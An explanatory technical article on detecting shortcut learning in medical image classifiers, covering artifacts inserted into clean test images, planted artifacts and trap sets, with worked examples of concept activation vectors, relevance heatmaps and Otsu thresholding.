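# Testing image classifiers for shortcuts by inserting artifacts into clean test images

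## Why ordinary test sets miss shortcuts

An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture and outputs one label from a fixed list. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which developers fit to thousands of labelled examples instead of writing rules by hand. To estimate how well a network will label new pictures, developers split their labelled images before training, usually at random, into a training set, which the network learns from, and a test set. The network's accuracy is the share of test images it labels correctly.

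Much of the work on this subject uses photographs of skin. The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) publishes large collections of dermoscopic images, close-ups of skin lesions taken through a magnifying instrument, and researchers use them to build classifiers that tell melanoma from harmless moles. In some of the images, a coloured band-aid lies beside the lesion. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) reports that the band-aids in the 2019 collection occur in only one of its eight lesion types, melanocytic nevus, the ordinary benign mole. A network can therefore reduce its training error by treating a band-aid as evidence that a lesion is harmless. If a patient with melanoma later has a band-aid in the frame, the network can miss the cancer.

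The band-aid is an artifact, a feature of the image that is irrelevant to the correct label. Its link with benign moles is a spurious correlation because it holds in this collection but may not hold elsewhere. A decision rule that relies on such a link is a shortcut. Many papers call the use of shortcuts "Clever Hans" behaviour, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to the body language of the people around it.

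Artifacts are common in these images. Wegley, Hoog and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy*, annotated the 25,331 images of ISIC 2019 and found dark circular borders in 9,187 of them, rulers in 3,445 and surgical ink in 621, but did not count band-aids. An artifact becomes a problem when it appears more often with one label than with others. If dark borders were spread evenly over all diagnoses, a network would gain nothing by using them.

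### A small example with numbers

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 images, half benign and half malignant. A band-aid appears in 90% of the benign images and none of the malignant ones. A test set of 2,000 images drawn at random from this dataset would have about 1,000 of each kind, and about 900 of the benign ones would show a band-aid.

Suppose a rule ignores the lesion and outputs "benign" when there is a band-aid and "malignant" when there is none. On the test set, it correctly labels the 900 benign images with band-aids and all 1,000 malignant images. Its accuracy is 1,900 out of 2,000, or 95%, which would lead a reader to think the problem was nearly solved.

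We can compare this rule with two others. One uses only the lesion and is right 95% of the time, whatever else is in the picture. The other outputs "benign" whenever the picture contains a band-aid and otherwise uses the lesion. The table gives the accuracy of all three rules on the same 2,000 images as collected, with every band-aid removed, and with a band-aid on every image.

| Rule | As collected | No band-aids | Band-aid on every image |
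|---|---|---|---|
| Band-aid only | 95% | 50% | 50% |
| Lesion only | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Band-aid first, then lesion | 97% | 95% | 50% |

On the original test images, the rule that uses only the band-aid scores the same as the rule that uses only the lesion, and the rule that uses both scores highest. A developer who picks the model with the best test score would therefore pick one that relies on the band-aid. When every image has a band-aid, both rules that use it label every malignant lesion benign.

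A larger test set would not help, because the random draw takes training and test images from the same pool, so both sets share its correlations. If the pool contains no malignant lesions with band-aids, no test set drawn from it will contain any. Repeating the split does not help either. In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) trained networks to recognise diseased sugar beet leaves from images that record many wavelengths of light. The networks averaged 99% balanced accuracy (the mean of the accuracies on each class) over five different splits, but maps of which image regions drove the output showed that, for diseased samples, the networks relied on the nutrient gel under the leaf.

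### The same blind spot in real skin data

The invented numbers are more extreme than the real ones. Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, retrieved 21,804 images from the ISIC archive. Coloured patches appeared in 8,973 of the 19,298 benign images and in none of the 2,506 malignant ones. A rule that used the patch and nothing else would be right on only about 53% of that collection, so a network has to learn something about lesions too. The mixed rule in the table is the realistic worry. (Nauta and colleagues describe the patches as colour calibration charts, where others say band-aids. The test works the same way for either.)

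An ordinary test score can reveal little about such a network, as an earlier experiment shows. In *Interpretations are Useful*, Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019) trained one network on ISIC images, including those with patches, and another on only the images without patches. They scored both by AUC, the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen malignant image a higher cancer score than a randomly chosen benign one. Both networks scored 0.93 on the whole test set.

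Removing the images with patches from the test set does not isolate the effect of the patches, because the removed images can differ from the rest in other ways. When we scored the networks again without those images, the first fell to 0.87, but the second, which had never trained on a patch, also fell, to 0.88. Most of the drop must therefore have another cause. Nauta and colleagues, who saw a similar pattern in their own results, suggest that the patches may tend to accompany lesions that are clearly benign anyway, so removing those images leaves a harder test.

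### Changing only the artifact

Comparing each image with an altered copy of itself avoids this problem. The tester adds the artifact to a held-out image, keeps the label, and runs both versions through the same trained network. The label still applies because a band-aid does not change whether a lesion is a melanoma or a mole. Both versions show the same lesion, so differences in difficulty between cases do not affect the comparison. If the output changes, something about the insertion changed it.

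The method uses two test sets. The clean test set consists of held-out images with no artifact added. The biased test set, which many papers call "poisoned" or "attacked", consists of the same images with the artifact inserted, regardless of class. The accuracy gap is the accuracy on the clean set minus the accuracy on the biased set.

1. Choose an artifact that the network may depend on, and note its target class, the class it accompanies in training.
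2. Locate the artifact in images that contain it, marking its pixels by hand or with the help of the network's own activations.
3. Insert it into held-out images of every class and leave the labels alone.
4. Compare accuracy on the clean and biased sets.
5. Interpret the gap, checking whether the new errors run towards the target class.

The table shows that the result of the fourth step depends on the choice of clean set. Some papers use the original test set, including its images with real band-aids, while others use only images without the artifact. For the band-aid-only rule, the accuracy gap is 45 points with the first choice and zero with the second. It is zero because the rule labels every image malignant in one of the two sets being compared and benign in the other, so it is right half the time in both. Trained networks seldom rely on an artifact this completely, but overall accuracy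 can still hide a shift in errors from one class to another.

Inserting the artifact may also cover part of the lesion or leave an edge unlike anything in the training images. A drop in accuracy is therefore evidence of a shortcut only to the extent that these side effects did not cause it.

### How the method developed

Researchers used paired images before they inserted artifacts automatically. In 2019, Winkler and colleagues at Heidelberg University published a set of images showing the same lesions with and without surgical markings. Some markings were real ink on the patient's skin, and the team added others electronically. *Skin Deep Unlearning* (2021) reused this set.

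In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019) tested how much neural networks relied on colour to classify handwritten digits. They coloured a fifth of the training images of one digit, then used two test sets, one with the same proportion of coloured images and one in which every image was coloured. All the networks scored about 99% on the first set. On the second, some lost little accuracy, while others fell as low as 10%, which is what guessing among ten digits would achieve. So networks with similar accuracy on a realistic test set differed greatly in how much they relied on colour. The colour is a planted artifact, one that researchers add to part of the training data to create a known spurious correlation, whereas a band-aid that was in the original photographs is a real artifact.

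Later papers usually credit Schramowski and colleagues with evaluation on poisoned data, although their method was slightly different. In one experiment, they put a small grey square in a corner of every clothing image. The square's shade depended on the label in training and was random in the test set. A simple network classified 97% of the training images and 48% of the test images correctly. They had no test set of sugar beet leaves without the confounding gel, so they replaced the background of every test image with average values. Balanced accuracy fell from 99% to 81% when the averages came from the background regions, and to 50% when they came from whole images. The size of the drop evidently depends on the edit as well as the shortcut, and the same problem applies to inserted artifacts.

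Nauta and colleagues moved from replacing backgrounds to inserting a real artifact. They cut coloured patches out of benign images and pasted them into the malignant images of their test set, then discarded the images in which a patch overlapped the lesion, leaving 361 of 492. Of the malignant lesions that their network had classified correctly, it classified 69.5% as benign once a patch was present. They had followed the architecture and training recipe of Rieger and colleagues, so their network was closely related to one with an AUC of 0.93.

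Their approach depended on finding the patches by colour, using masks that Rieger and colleagues had made. This works for bright patches on skin but poorly for most other artifacts. *Reveal to Revise* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2023) automated the step. Its framework searches a trained network for suspicious features, locates a feature in the images that contain it, cuts it out and inserts it into clean test images. It then corrects the network and repeats the test. The paper applied the framework to images of skin lesions and to X-rays of children's hands, where the task is to estimate bone age. One artifact in the X-rays was the letter "L" that radiologists place beside the hand to mark the side of the body. Because the images are scaled to make all hands a similar size, the letter looks larger next to a small child's hand, and a network can estimate age from the letter's size.

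The coloured patches remain a standard test case. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) used them to evaluate a method for making a trained network rely less on a known artifact. Researchers have also used the comparison on models other than conventional classifiers. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) tested models that take both text and images by adding four purple dots, resembling a dermatologist's pen marks, to synthetic pictures of skin and measuring how the log-probability of the answer "malignant" changed.

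The 2025 framework of Pahde and colleagues extends *Reveal to Revise* with tools that help people find and mark the affected images. It covers four medical datasets:

- ISIC 2019 contains 25,331 dermoscopic images of skin lesions in eight diagnostic classes.
- HyperKvasir contains 10,662 endoscopy images of the digestive tract, which Pahde and colleagues sort into "disease" and "no disease".
- CheXpert contains 224,316 chest radiographs from 65,240 patients; the framework uses 28,878 of them, with labels for pacemakers, to detect an enlarged heart.
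- PTB-XL contains 21,837 ten-second electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity over twelve channels, so the artifact here is a stretch of constant signal in one channel instead of an object in a picture.

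## Choosing the artifact and the design of the biased set

The tester first has to choose an artifact, which may already be in the dataset. In the three image collections that Pahde and colleagues used in 2025, band-aids occur only beside ordinary moles, light reflections mainly with benign keratosis (a harmless skin growth), insertion tubes mainly in endoscopy images without disease, and pacemakers mainly in chest radiographs that show an enlarged heart. The researcher can also plant an artifact in the training data.

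### Real artifacts

With a real artifact, the tester can examine the network that a clinic would use and does not need to retrain it. For example, *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) added band-aids, rulers and reddened skin to clean images of skin lesions and compared the accuracy of an original network with that of two corrected versions.

The drawback is that nobody knows in advance whether the network relies on the artifact. If accuracy barely changes, the accuracy gap alone doesn't show whether the network ignores band-aids or the pasted band-aid looks too little like a real one for the network to respond. Someone also has to find the images that contain the artifact. Pahde and colleagues could reuse other teams' labels for band-aids, rulers and pacemakers, but most artifacts have no such labels.

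Some real artifacts have no clear outline, so they can't be cut out of one image and pasted into another. Reddened skin, for example, covers most of a picture, so the SemanticLens researchers imitated it by laying a uniform pink over the image, using the average colour of test images with red skin. The test therefore uses a synthetic version of an artifact that occurs in the training data.

Choosing the artifact also requires some medical judgement, because the label must stay correct after the insertion. A pacemaker is a borderline case. Pasting one into a radiograph does not enlarge the heart, so the label holds. But patients with pacemakers may have enlarged hearts more often in any hospital. If so, a network that uses the pacemaker follows a rule that works on average but fails for patients who don't fit it. Whether that counts as a shortcut depends on what the clinic wants the network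 to detect.

### Planted artifacts

To plant an artifact, a researcher picks a class, adds the artifact to a fixed share of its training images (the planting rate), and trains a network on the modified data. They then add the same artifact to test images of every class. The researcher knows which images contain the artifact and, for a localised mark, which pixels it covers. The same program draws the artifact in both sets, so the test version matches the training version. The researcher also trains a second network on the unmodified data for comparison.

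Planting an artifact guarantees that it correlates with the class label, but a network could in principle ignore it. The researcher therefore has to check that accuracy falls when the artifact is inserted into clean test images before using the network to judge a correction method.

Planting an invented artifact in the training data requires training a new network, and the result describes a network that nobody intends to use. An invented artifact may also be easier to learn than a real one, and the real artifacts still in the dataset can interfere. Pahde and colleagues planted a black circle in skin images that imitates the view through a microscope, but many images in that collection already have a real dark border. When they grouped melanoma images by how their network had processed them, they found one cluster for the planted circle and another for a different type of black circle, so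 the network apparently distinguished the two to some degree. But even a "clean" network, trained on this collection without the planted circle, has learned from many images with dark circles.

Studies differ in which artifact they insert and how often. *Reveal to Revise* (Pahde et al.) adds a short text to the image with random size, position and rotation, so that a network could not detect it from a single location. *Debiasing Counterfactuals In the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Kumar, Fathi et al., 2023) adds a black dot with a 9-pixel radius to the centre of chest radiographs from a public pneumonia dataset.

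| Dataset | Planted artifact | Class that receives it | Share of the class | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC 2019 | Microscope-like black circle | Melanoma | 20% | Pahde and colleagues, 2025 |
| HyperKvasir | Timestamp | Disease | 10% | Pahde and colleagues, 2025 |
| CheXpert | Raised brightness | Enlarged heart (cardiomegaly) | 10% | Pahde and colleagues, 2025 |
| PTB-XL | Static noise in the first second of one channel | Thickened left heart chamber (left ventricular hypertrophy) | 50% | Pahde and colleagues, 2025 |
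| ISIC 2019 | "Clever Hans" text | Melanoma | 10% | Pahde and colleagues, 2023 |
| Pediatric Bone Age | "Clever Hans" text | Youngest of five age groups (0–46 months) | 50% | Pahde and colleagues, 2023 |
| RSNA pneumonia | Black dot | Pneumonia | 90% stated, 78% by the counts | Kumar and colleagues |

The last row has two figures because the paper is inconsistent. Kumar and colleagues write that they added the dot to 90% of the sick patients' images, but by their own counts 5,413 of 6,939 have it, which is 78%.

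More importantly, Kumar and colleagues also gave the dot to some healthy patients, which produces four subgroups, whereas Pahde and colleagues planted each artifact in exactly one class. Kumar and colleagues also built a parallel dataset from unaltered CheXpert radiographs by choosing images with and without medical devices such as pacemakers. The disease in this dataset is pleural effusion, fluid around the lungs.

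| Subgroup | Planted black dot | Real medical devices |
|---|---|---|
| Sick, with artifact | 5,413 | 2,600 |
| Sick, without artifact | 1,526 | 260 |
| Healthy, with artifact | 883 | 350 |
| Healthy, without artifact | 7,968 | 3,456 |

Kumar and colleagues measure accuracy separately in each subgroup instead of inserting the dot into every test image. A network that treats the artifact as a sign of disease will do well on the two large subgroups and badly on sick patients without the artifact and healthy patients with it. This method does not need paired images, but it compares different patients.

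### What the planting rate does

A higher rate strengthens the correlation between artifact and label. If an artifact appears in a share *k* of one class and nowhere else, and that class makes up a share *p* of the dataset, the correlation between the artifact and the class is

r = √( k(1 − p) / (1 − kp) ).

Melanomas make up about 18% of ISIC 2019. Inserting the artifact into 10% of the melanoma images and no others gives a correlation of 0.29 between the artifact and the melanoma label. The correlation is 0.41 at 20%, 0.67 at 50% and 0.94 at 90%. It rises fastest at low rates, so even the lowest rates in the table above produce a substantial correlation.

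The clearest evidence on how networks respond comes from *ICON decomposition* by Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), who planted a microscope artifact in ISIC 2019 melanomas at rates from 0 to 90%. They trained ten networks of the same type, one for each rate. The part of each network's balanced accuracy that depended on the artifact grew with the rate. The artifact's importance also grew according to ICON, their method for splitting the variation in a network's internal activations into shares for different concepts. The microscope's share at the output, among the artifacts and diagnoses they tracked, rose from about 0% to 43%.

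The planting rate also determines how much else the network has to learn. At 90%, the artifact alone identifies nine melanomas in ten, and only the remaining tenth require the network to use the lesion. At 10%, most melanomas do. But at every rate, all training images with the artifact are melanomas, so relying on the artifact when it is present never causes a training error. A low planting rate can therefore produce the mixed rule from the earlier band-aid example, which uses the artifact if present and the lesion otherwise. That rule fails badly on a test set with the artifact in every image.

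Kumar and colleagues' dot has a correlation of 0.69 with pneumonia, close to what a one-class artifact reaches when it is planted in 50% of melanomas. But 14% of the images with a dot show healthy patients, so a network that predicts pneumonia whenever a dot is present makes 883 mistakes across the dataset. Training therefore discourages this rule, while the one-class designs do nothing to discourage its equivalent. Studies with similar correlations can thus set up different shortcuts, and a planting rate means little unless the paper also reports how often the artifact appears in the other classes.

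A very high rate can hide the shortcut from detection tools that look for images a network processes in an unusual way. In the heart recordings, half the records of the affected class contained the planted noise. Pahde and colleagues found that these records formed a coherent group but did not stand out as unusual, which they tentatively attribute to the 50% rate. Lower rates are better for testing such tools.

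Accuracy gaps from different rows of the table are not comparable, because the rate, the artifact, the number of classes and the task all differ between rows. An experiment to measure how much correlation a training procedure tolerates should vary only the rate, as Rane and colleagues did, and include a rate of zero.

The zero-rate network can also show whether a measuring tool gives false alarms. Rane and colleagues examined theirs on sets of images in which the correlation between the microscope artifact and melanoma ranged from 0.30 to 0.94. ICON's estimate of the artifact's importance in the last two layers stayed below 1%. The estimate from a linear probe, another common tool that uses a simple classifier to try to detect a concept from a network's activations, rose with the correlation to as much as 12%. The network had not changed, so the rise was a false alarm caused by the images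 used to examine it. A biased test set with the artifact in every image avoids this problem because the artifact has no correlation with the label within that set.

### Selecting images instead of altering them

A tester who distrusts inserted artifacts can look for existing images in which the artifact appears with the label it doesn't usually accompany. Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020), in *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*, built "trap sets" this way. They labeled seven artifacts by hand in 2,594 ISIC images: dark corners, hair, gel borders, gel bubbles, rulers, ink and patches. The artifacts' correlations with malignancy were modest, so a network that used them would have scored little worse on an ordinary split. They therefore split the images to make the correlations stronger and opposite in the training and test sets.

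Suppose a collection has 100 malignant and 100 benign images, and a ruler appears in 60 of the malignant images and 40 of the benign ones. The correlation between rulers and malignancy is only 0.2. The researcher puts the 40 malignant images without a ruler and the 40 benign images with one into the test set, and leaves the rest for training. Every malignant training image then has a ruler and no benign one does, while the test set is the reverse. A network that classifies images as malignant only when they contain a ruler would have 100% accuracy on the training set and 0% on the test set.

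Real collections do not divide so neatly, because an image takes all its artifacts with it into whichever set it joins. Bissoto, Barata and colleagues (2022), in *Artifact-based Domain Generalization of Skin Lesion Models*, extended the method to ISIC 2019 and made the bias adjustable. A level between 0 and 1 sets the probability that an image follows the trap procedure instead of a random draw. At level 0 the result is an ordinary random split. These are the correlations with malignancy for five of the seven artifacts:

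| Artifact | Level 0, training | Level 0, test | Level 1, training | Level 1, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark corners | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.36 | −0.44 |
| Rulers | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.35 | −0.34 |
| Hair | −0.10 | −0.11 | −0.28 | 0.30 |
| Gel bubbles | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Patches | −0.14 | −0.15 | −0.06 | −0.32 |

At level 1, a network with ordinary training reached an AUC of only 0.58 on the trap test set, where 0.5 is chance. The researchers then divided the training images into groups by artifact and label and concentrated training on the group with the highest error, which raised the AUC to 0.68. The AUC rose to 0.74 when they also replaced the skin around each test lesion with random noise and enlarged the lesion to fill the frame.

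The noise alone had a surprisingly large effect, lifting the ordinary network above 0.72 without any retraining. So the network had learned useful features of lesions even from heavily biased data, but the artifacts were overriding them. This means a network can score poorly on a trap set even when it has learned something about the disease.

### What selection gains and loses

Selected images are real photographs, so they have no pasted edges, nothing has been added over the lesion, and the artifact looks exactly as it does in the clinic. A trap set also tests the classifier on several artifacts together, in the combinations that occur in real images.

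When existing images with and without an artifact are compared, the artifact may not be the only difference between them. *Guiding Models to Mitigate Bias in Skin Lesion Analysis* (Bissoto, 2024) cites results from the ISIC 2019 challenge, in which classifiers detected 70% of melanomas on average but only 53% of those with pen markings. The markings may have misled the classifiers, because they were more common with two other diagnoses in the training data. Or doctors may tend to mark lesions that are hard to diagnose anyway. Existing images can't show which explanation is right, but adding ink to an unmarked melanoma and testing it again could.

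Selection also leaves few images to test on. Kumar and colleagues had 260 sick patients without a medical device and randomly assigned a fifth of their data to the test set, which would include about 52 of these patients. If a network classifies 80% of them correctly, the 95% margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way. Insertion can use the whole clean test set.

The most serious limit of selection is that it cannot supply combinations missing from the data. The band-aid problem arises because patches appear with benign lesions and almost never with malignant ones. To reverse that correlation, a researcher would need malignant lesions with patches. Without them, the correlation for patches in the table stays negative in both sets and is stronger in the test set than in training. A network that treats a patch as a sign of a benign lesion would score better on this trap test for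 doing so. Selection therefore works worst for the artifact with the most one-sided distribution, which is also the one a tester should worry about most.

Like planting, trap sets require the researcher to train a network on the biased training half, so the result applies to a training method and not a finished product. Trap sets also need artifact labels for every image. For the larger 2022 collection, Bissoto and colleagues used classifiers to produce these labels, so some are presumably wrong. Success on a trap set may not extend to other artifacts. In the 2024 talk, Bissoto concluded that robustness to the known artifacts had not made the networks more robust in general.

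*SwordBench* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) uses both selection and insertion to compare methods for removing an unwanted concept from a network's internal activations. It uses unaltered images, including some from ISIC, to test whether a method can detect the concept and whether removing it harms performance on images that never contained it. It uses only images with an inserted concept to test whether the removal worked, because only these images come in pairs, with and without the concept, and have a known right answer.

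### Matching the design to the question

| Question | Suitable design | What the tester must know or have beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Does this finished network rely on a particular artifact? | Insert the real artifact into clean test images of every class | Which class the artifact accompanies; images that contain it, and where; a way to insert it without changing the correct label |
| Can a detection or correction method deal with a shortcut whose source is certain? | Plant an artifact in one class, and train a comparison network without it | The full training data; how often similar artifacts already occur; proof that the network uses the planted one |
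| How strong must a correlation be before a training method produces a shortcut? | Plant the same artifact at several rates, including zero | The full training data; enough computing time to train one network per rate |
| Does a training method resist several real artifacts in unaltered images? | Trap sets with an adjustable bias level | Labels for every artifact in every image; enough images of each artifact with each diagnosis |
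| Does a finished network make more errors when the artifact is present? | Compare subgroups of existing test images | Artifact labels for the test set; other differences between the subgroups, such as how hard the cases are |

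## Locating the artifact in images that contain it

To paste a real band-aid into a clean image, a tester must first find donor images, which contain the artifact, and identify the artifact's pixels in them. An artifact mask is a map of those pixels. Testers don't need to do this search for planted artifacts.

Doing all of this by hand is slow in a collection of tens of thousands of images. In their 2025 framework, Pahde and colleagues get most of the information from the trained network. If a network has learned to respond to band-aids, its activations (the numbers its layers compute between the pixels and the label) will differ between images with and without one. The procedure has five steps:

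1. Collect a first set of images that contain the artifact.
2. Find the direction in which the artifact shifts the activations of one layer.
3. Rank the other images by how far they lie in that direction, inspect the top ones by hand, correct the labels and repeat the second step.
4. Trace an image's score back to its pixels, which gives a heatmap.
5. Apply a threshold to the heatmap to get a mask.

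### Finding the images

The set of images that contain the artifact can be small. If nobody has labelled the artifact, Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) can help find them. It computes a relevance heatmap for each image, showing how much each pixel contributed to the network's output, and groups images with similar heatmaps. A person then checks any group that stands apart from the rest for a shared artifact.

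This can miss artifacts. In *Reveal to Revise*, Pahde and colleagues found no such group for the "L" markers in X-rays of children's hands. They noticed the markers only when they looked at the images in which individual neurons mattered most to the prediction.

The second step produces a concept activation vector (CAV), a direction in the activations that represents the artifact. A layer of an image network usually has many channels. Each channel responds to a kind of pattern and has one activation for every position in a coarse grid over the image. Pahde and colleagues keep only the highest activation in each channel, so the artifact's position doesn't matter. Each image *x* becomes a list of numbers *a(x)*, one per channel, and the CAV *h* is a list of the same length. Researchers usually take one of the deeper layers, but *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut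 Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports that shallower layers may represent some concepts better.

The score of an image is the product of the two lists, channel by channel, added up:

s = h · a(x) = h₁a₁ + h₂a₂ + … + hₘaₘ

Suppose a layer has three channels, which respond to strong colours, straight edges and brown pigment. The average activations are 5, 4 and 2 in images with a band-aid and 1, 2 and 2.5 in the others. The simplest CAV is the difference between these averages, (4, 2, −0.5). Here are the scores of three images that nobody has labelled yet:

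| Image | Colour | Edges | Pigment | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 | 2 | 16 + 6 − 1 = 21 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 + 6 − 1.5 = 8.5 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 + 2 − 2 = 0 |

The tester opens image A and finds a band-aid. Image B contains a ruler, whose straight edges raised the score. The tester moves A into the band-aid group, leaves B in the other group and calculates the CAV again. The tester repeats this until inspecting the top images no longer changes any labels.

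Readers who compare papers should check which way the CAV points. In *Reveal to Revise*, it points from images with the artifact towards images without it, so images with the artifact get the lowest scores.

A variant of the 2025 framework replaces activations with relevance, which is how much each channel contributed to the score of a chosen class. This variant can separate cases where the same object is an artifact for one class and a valid feature for another.

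### From a score to a mask

The fourth step uses Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP), a method for tracing a network's output back to its input. LRP starts with a number at the output and divides it among the neurons that produced it, roughly in proportion to what each contributed. It repeats this layer by layer until every pixel has a share. An ordinary heatmap starts from the score of a class, such as melanoma. To locate an artifact, Pahde and colleagues start in the middle of the network instead, with the elementwise product of the activations and the CAV:

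R(x) = a(x) ∘ h

For image A, this is (16, 6, −1). The three numbers add up to this layer's band-aid score of 21, so the heatmap will show which pixels raised that score, regardless of the network's diagnosis.

Suppose three quarters of the colour activation came from the band-aid and the rest from a reddish lesion. Two thirds of the edge activation came from the band-aid and the rest from hair, and all the pigment activation came from the lesion. The backward pass then divides the score like this:

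| Region | From colour | From edges | From pigment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Band-aid | 12 | 4 | 0 | 16 |
| Lesion | 4 | 0 | −1 | 3 |
| Hair | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

About 76% of the relevance is on the band-aid. A real heatmap has a value for every pixel, and the tester still has to decide which values are high enough to count.

For this, the framework uses a method that Nobuyuki Otsu published in 1975. Otsu's method tries every possible threshold. Each one splits the pixels into a low group and a high group, and the method calculates

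w_low × w_high × (m_high − m_low)²

where *w* is a group's share of the pixels and *m* is its mean value. It keeps the threshold that gives the largest result, which is also the one that makes the values within each group as similar as possible.

Suppose eight pixels have relevance 0, 1, 1, 2, 7, 8, 8 and 9. A threshold between 2 and 7 splits them into two groups of four with means of 1 and 8, so the between-group variance is 0.5 × 0.5 × 49 = 12.25. Moving the threshold up to between 7 and 8, or down to between 1 and 2, reduces the variance to about 8.8. Otsu's method therefore marks the last four pixels as the artifact.

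The method needs no training or tuning. But it splits any heatmap whose values vary, so it produces a mask even for an image without a band-aid. The framework therefore runs the last two steps only on images already labelled as containing the artifact.

### Two kinds of CAV

The example used a difference of averages because it is easy to calculate. Most researchers have instead taken the CAV from the weights of a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that separates two groups with the boundary that leaves the widest margin between them. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) showed that the SVM's direction can differ from the direction in which the artifact shifts the activations. They proposed using the difference of averages instead and named it the Pattern-CAV.

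An example with two channels shows why the directions differ. Suppose a band-aid raises channel 1 by 1 and doesn't affect channel 2. Lighting adds the same amount *n* to both channels, and *n* varies a lot from image to image. The activations are (1 + n, n) with a band-aid and (n, n) without.

A classifier can cancel the lighting by subtracting channel 2 from channel 1. With a CAV of (1, −1), every band-aid image scores 1 and every other image scores 0, so the CAV detects band-aids perfectly. But the negative weight on channel 2 is unrelated to band-aids, and in a heatmap it would put negative relevance on whatever pixels drive that channel.

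If the lighting is the same on average in both groups, the Pattern-CAV is (1, 0), which is exactly the change a band-aid makes. Its scores are 1 + n for images with a band-aid and n for those without, so the two groups overlap when the lighting varies by more than 1. An SVM's CAV is therefore better for finding artifact images, while a Pattern-CAV is better for modelling how the artifact changes the activations.

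Pahde and colleagues tested this with artifacts they could add and remove. They planted timestamps in 1% of the melanoma images in ISIC 2019 and raised the brightness of 20% of the hand X-rays in one age group. They also generated cartoon-like pictures of birds in which a single body part defined each class. Since every image had a version with the feature and one without, the difference between the two versions' activations gave the true direction. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, a widely used image network, the Pattern-CAV was closer to the true direction, while the SVM separated the two groups better.

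The Pattern-CAV was also more robust to labeling errors. When the researchers labeled a growing share of clean images as containing the timestamp, the CAVs from classifiers deteriorated quickly, while the Pattern-CAV stayed accurate. This matters in the first round of the search, when the set of artifact images is small and may contain mistakes. Fitting both kinds takes little work, so a tester can rank images with one and build heatmaps with the other.

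Evidence that Pattern-CAVs give better heatmaps is less direct. In the bird pictures, maps based on Pattern-CAVs marked the right body part in VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, while maps based on SVMs were noisy. In ResNet18, both kinds of map spread over the whole image. But these maps multiplied the CAV by the gradient of the network's output, not by the activations.

A Pattern-CAV also picks up anything else that tends to accompany the artifact. If the clinic that uses band-aids also has brighter lamps, the difference between the averages includes the effect of the lamps. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) adjusts the CAVs of related concepts until they are perpendicular to one another. In a test with timestamps planted in photographs of faces, the heatmap from an ordinary CAV marked areas besides the timestamp. The heatmap from the adjusted CAV put a larger share of the relevance on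 the timestamp.

### How well retrieval works

To measure retrieval, Pahde and colleagues trained SVM-CAVs and ranked unseen test images by score. They report average precision, which is higher when artifact images rank near the top. It is calculated by finding, at each artifact image, the share of images ranked up to and including that one that contain the artifact, then averaging these shares. If the only three pacemaker images rank 1st, 2nd and 5th, the average precision is (1/1 + 2/2 + 3/5) / 3 = 0.87. If they rank 6th, 12th and 20th, it is 0.16.

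Those two values happen to match the results for pacemakers in VGG16, where average precision was 0.16 at the fourth convolutional layer and 0.87 at the tenth. Precision is probably lower at the fourth layer because early layers respond mostly to simple features such as edges and colours, which a pacemaker shares with much else in a chest radiograph. Band-aids are easier to find, with an average precision of at least 0.98 at every layer tested in VGG16 and ResNet50.

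CAVs usually did better than the best single neuron, but not always. For band-aids in VGG16, no neuron in the tested layers exceeded 0.44. In the last block of ResNet50, however, one neuron reached 0.95 for pacemakers, compared with 0.77 for the CAV. Checking a few single neurons takes little effort and is sometimes worthwhile.

The rankings also exposed missing labels. Among the images without a ruler or pacemaker label, examples from the top 1% of scores did contain one, and a high-scoring image without a skin-marker label had barely visible ink. The reported precision is therefore probably a little too low for these artifacts, since a correct find counts as an error when the label is missing. A tester can use the same ranking to find images with overlooked artifacts and remove them from the clean test set.

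### How well localization works

Localization is harder to measure because it requires true masks for comparison. Pahde and colleagues had true masks only for planted artifacts, so they used the timestamp in the endoscopy images and the microscope-like black circle in the skin images. Their main measure was intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the computed and true masks divided by the area that at least one of them covers. It runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. If both masks cover 100 pixels and share 81 of them, the IoU is 81/119, or 0.68.

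The table gives retrieval and localization results for the same layers. The first two result columns are average precision and the last two are IoU.

| Network and layer | Pacemaker, retrieval | Timestamp, retrieval | Timestamp, mask overlap | Microscope circle, mask overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, layer 4 | 0.16 | 0.85 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| VGG16, layer 7 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.11 |
| VGG16, layer 10 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.11 |
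| VGG16, layer 13 | 0.82 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.08 |
| ResNet50, block 1 | 0.26 | 0.87 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| ResNet50, block 2 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.12 |
| ResNet50, block 3 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.09 |
| ResNet50, block 4 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 0.04 |

The timestamp masks are usable at the better layers, with an IoU of up to 0.68. The masks for the microscope circle are poor at every layer, with an IoU of 0.04 to 0.16, because both networks respond only to the circle's border. Up to 55% of the relevance fell inside the true mask, but a thin line along the edge leaves most of the area unmarked. If a true mask covers 10,000 pixels and the computed mask marks 1,000 of those and nothing else, the IoU is 0.10.

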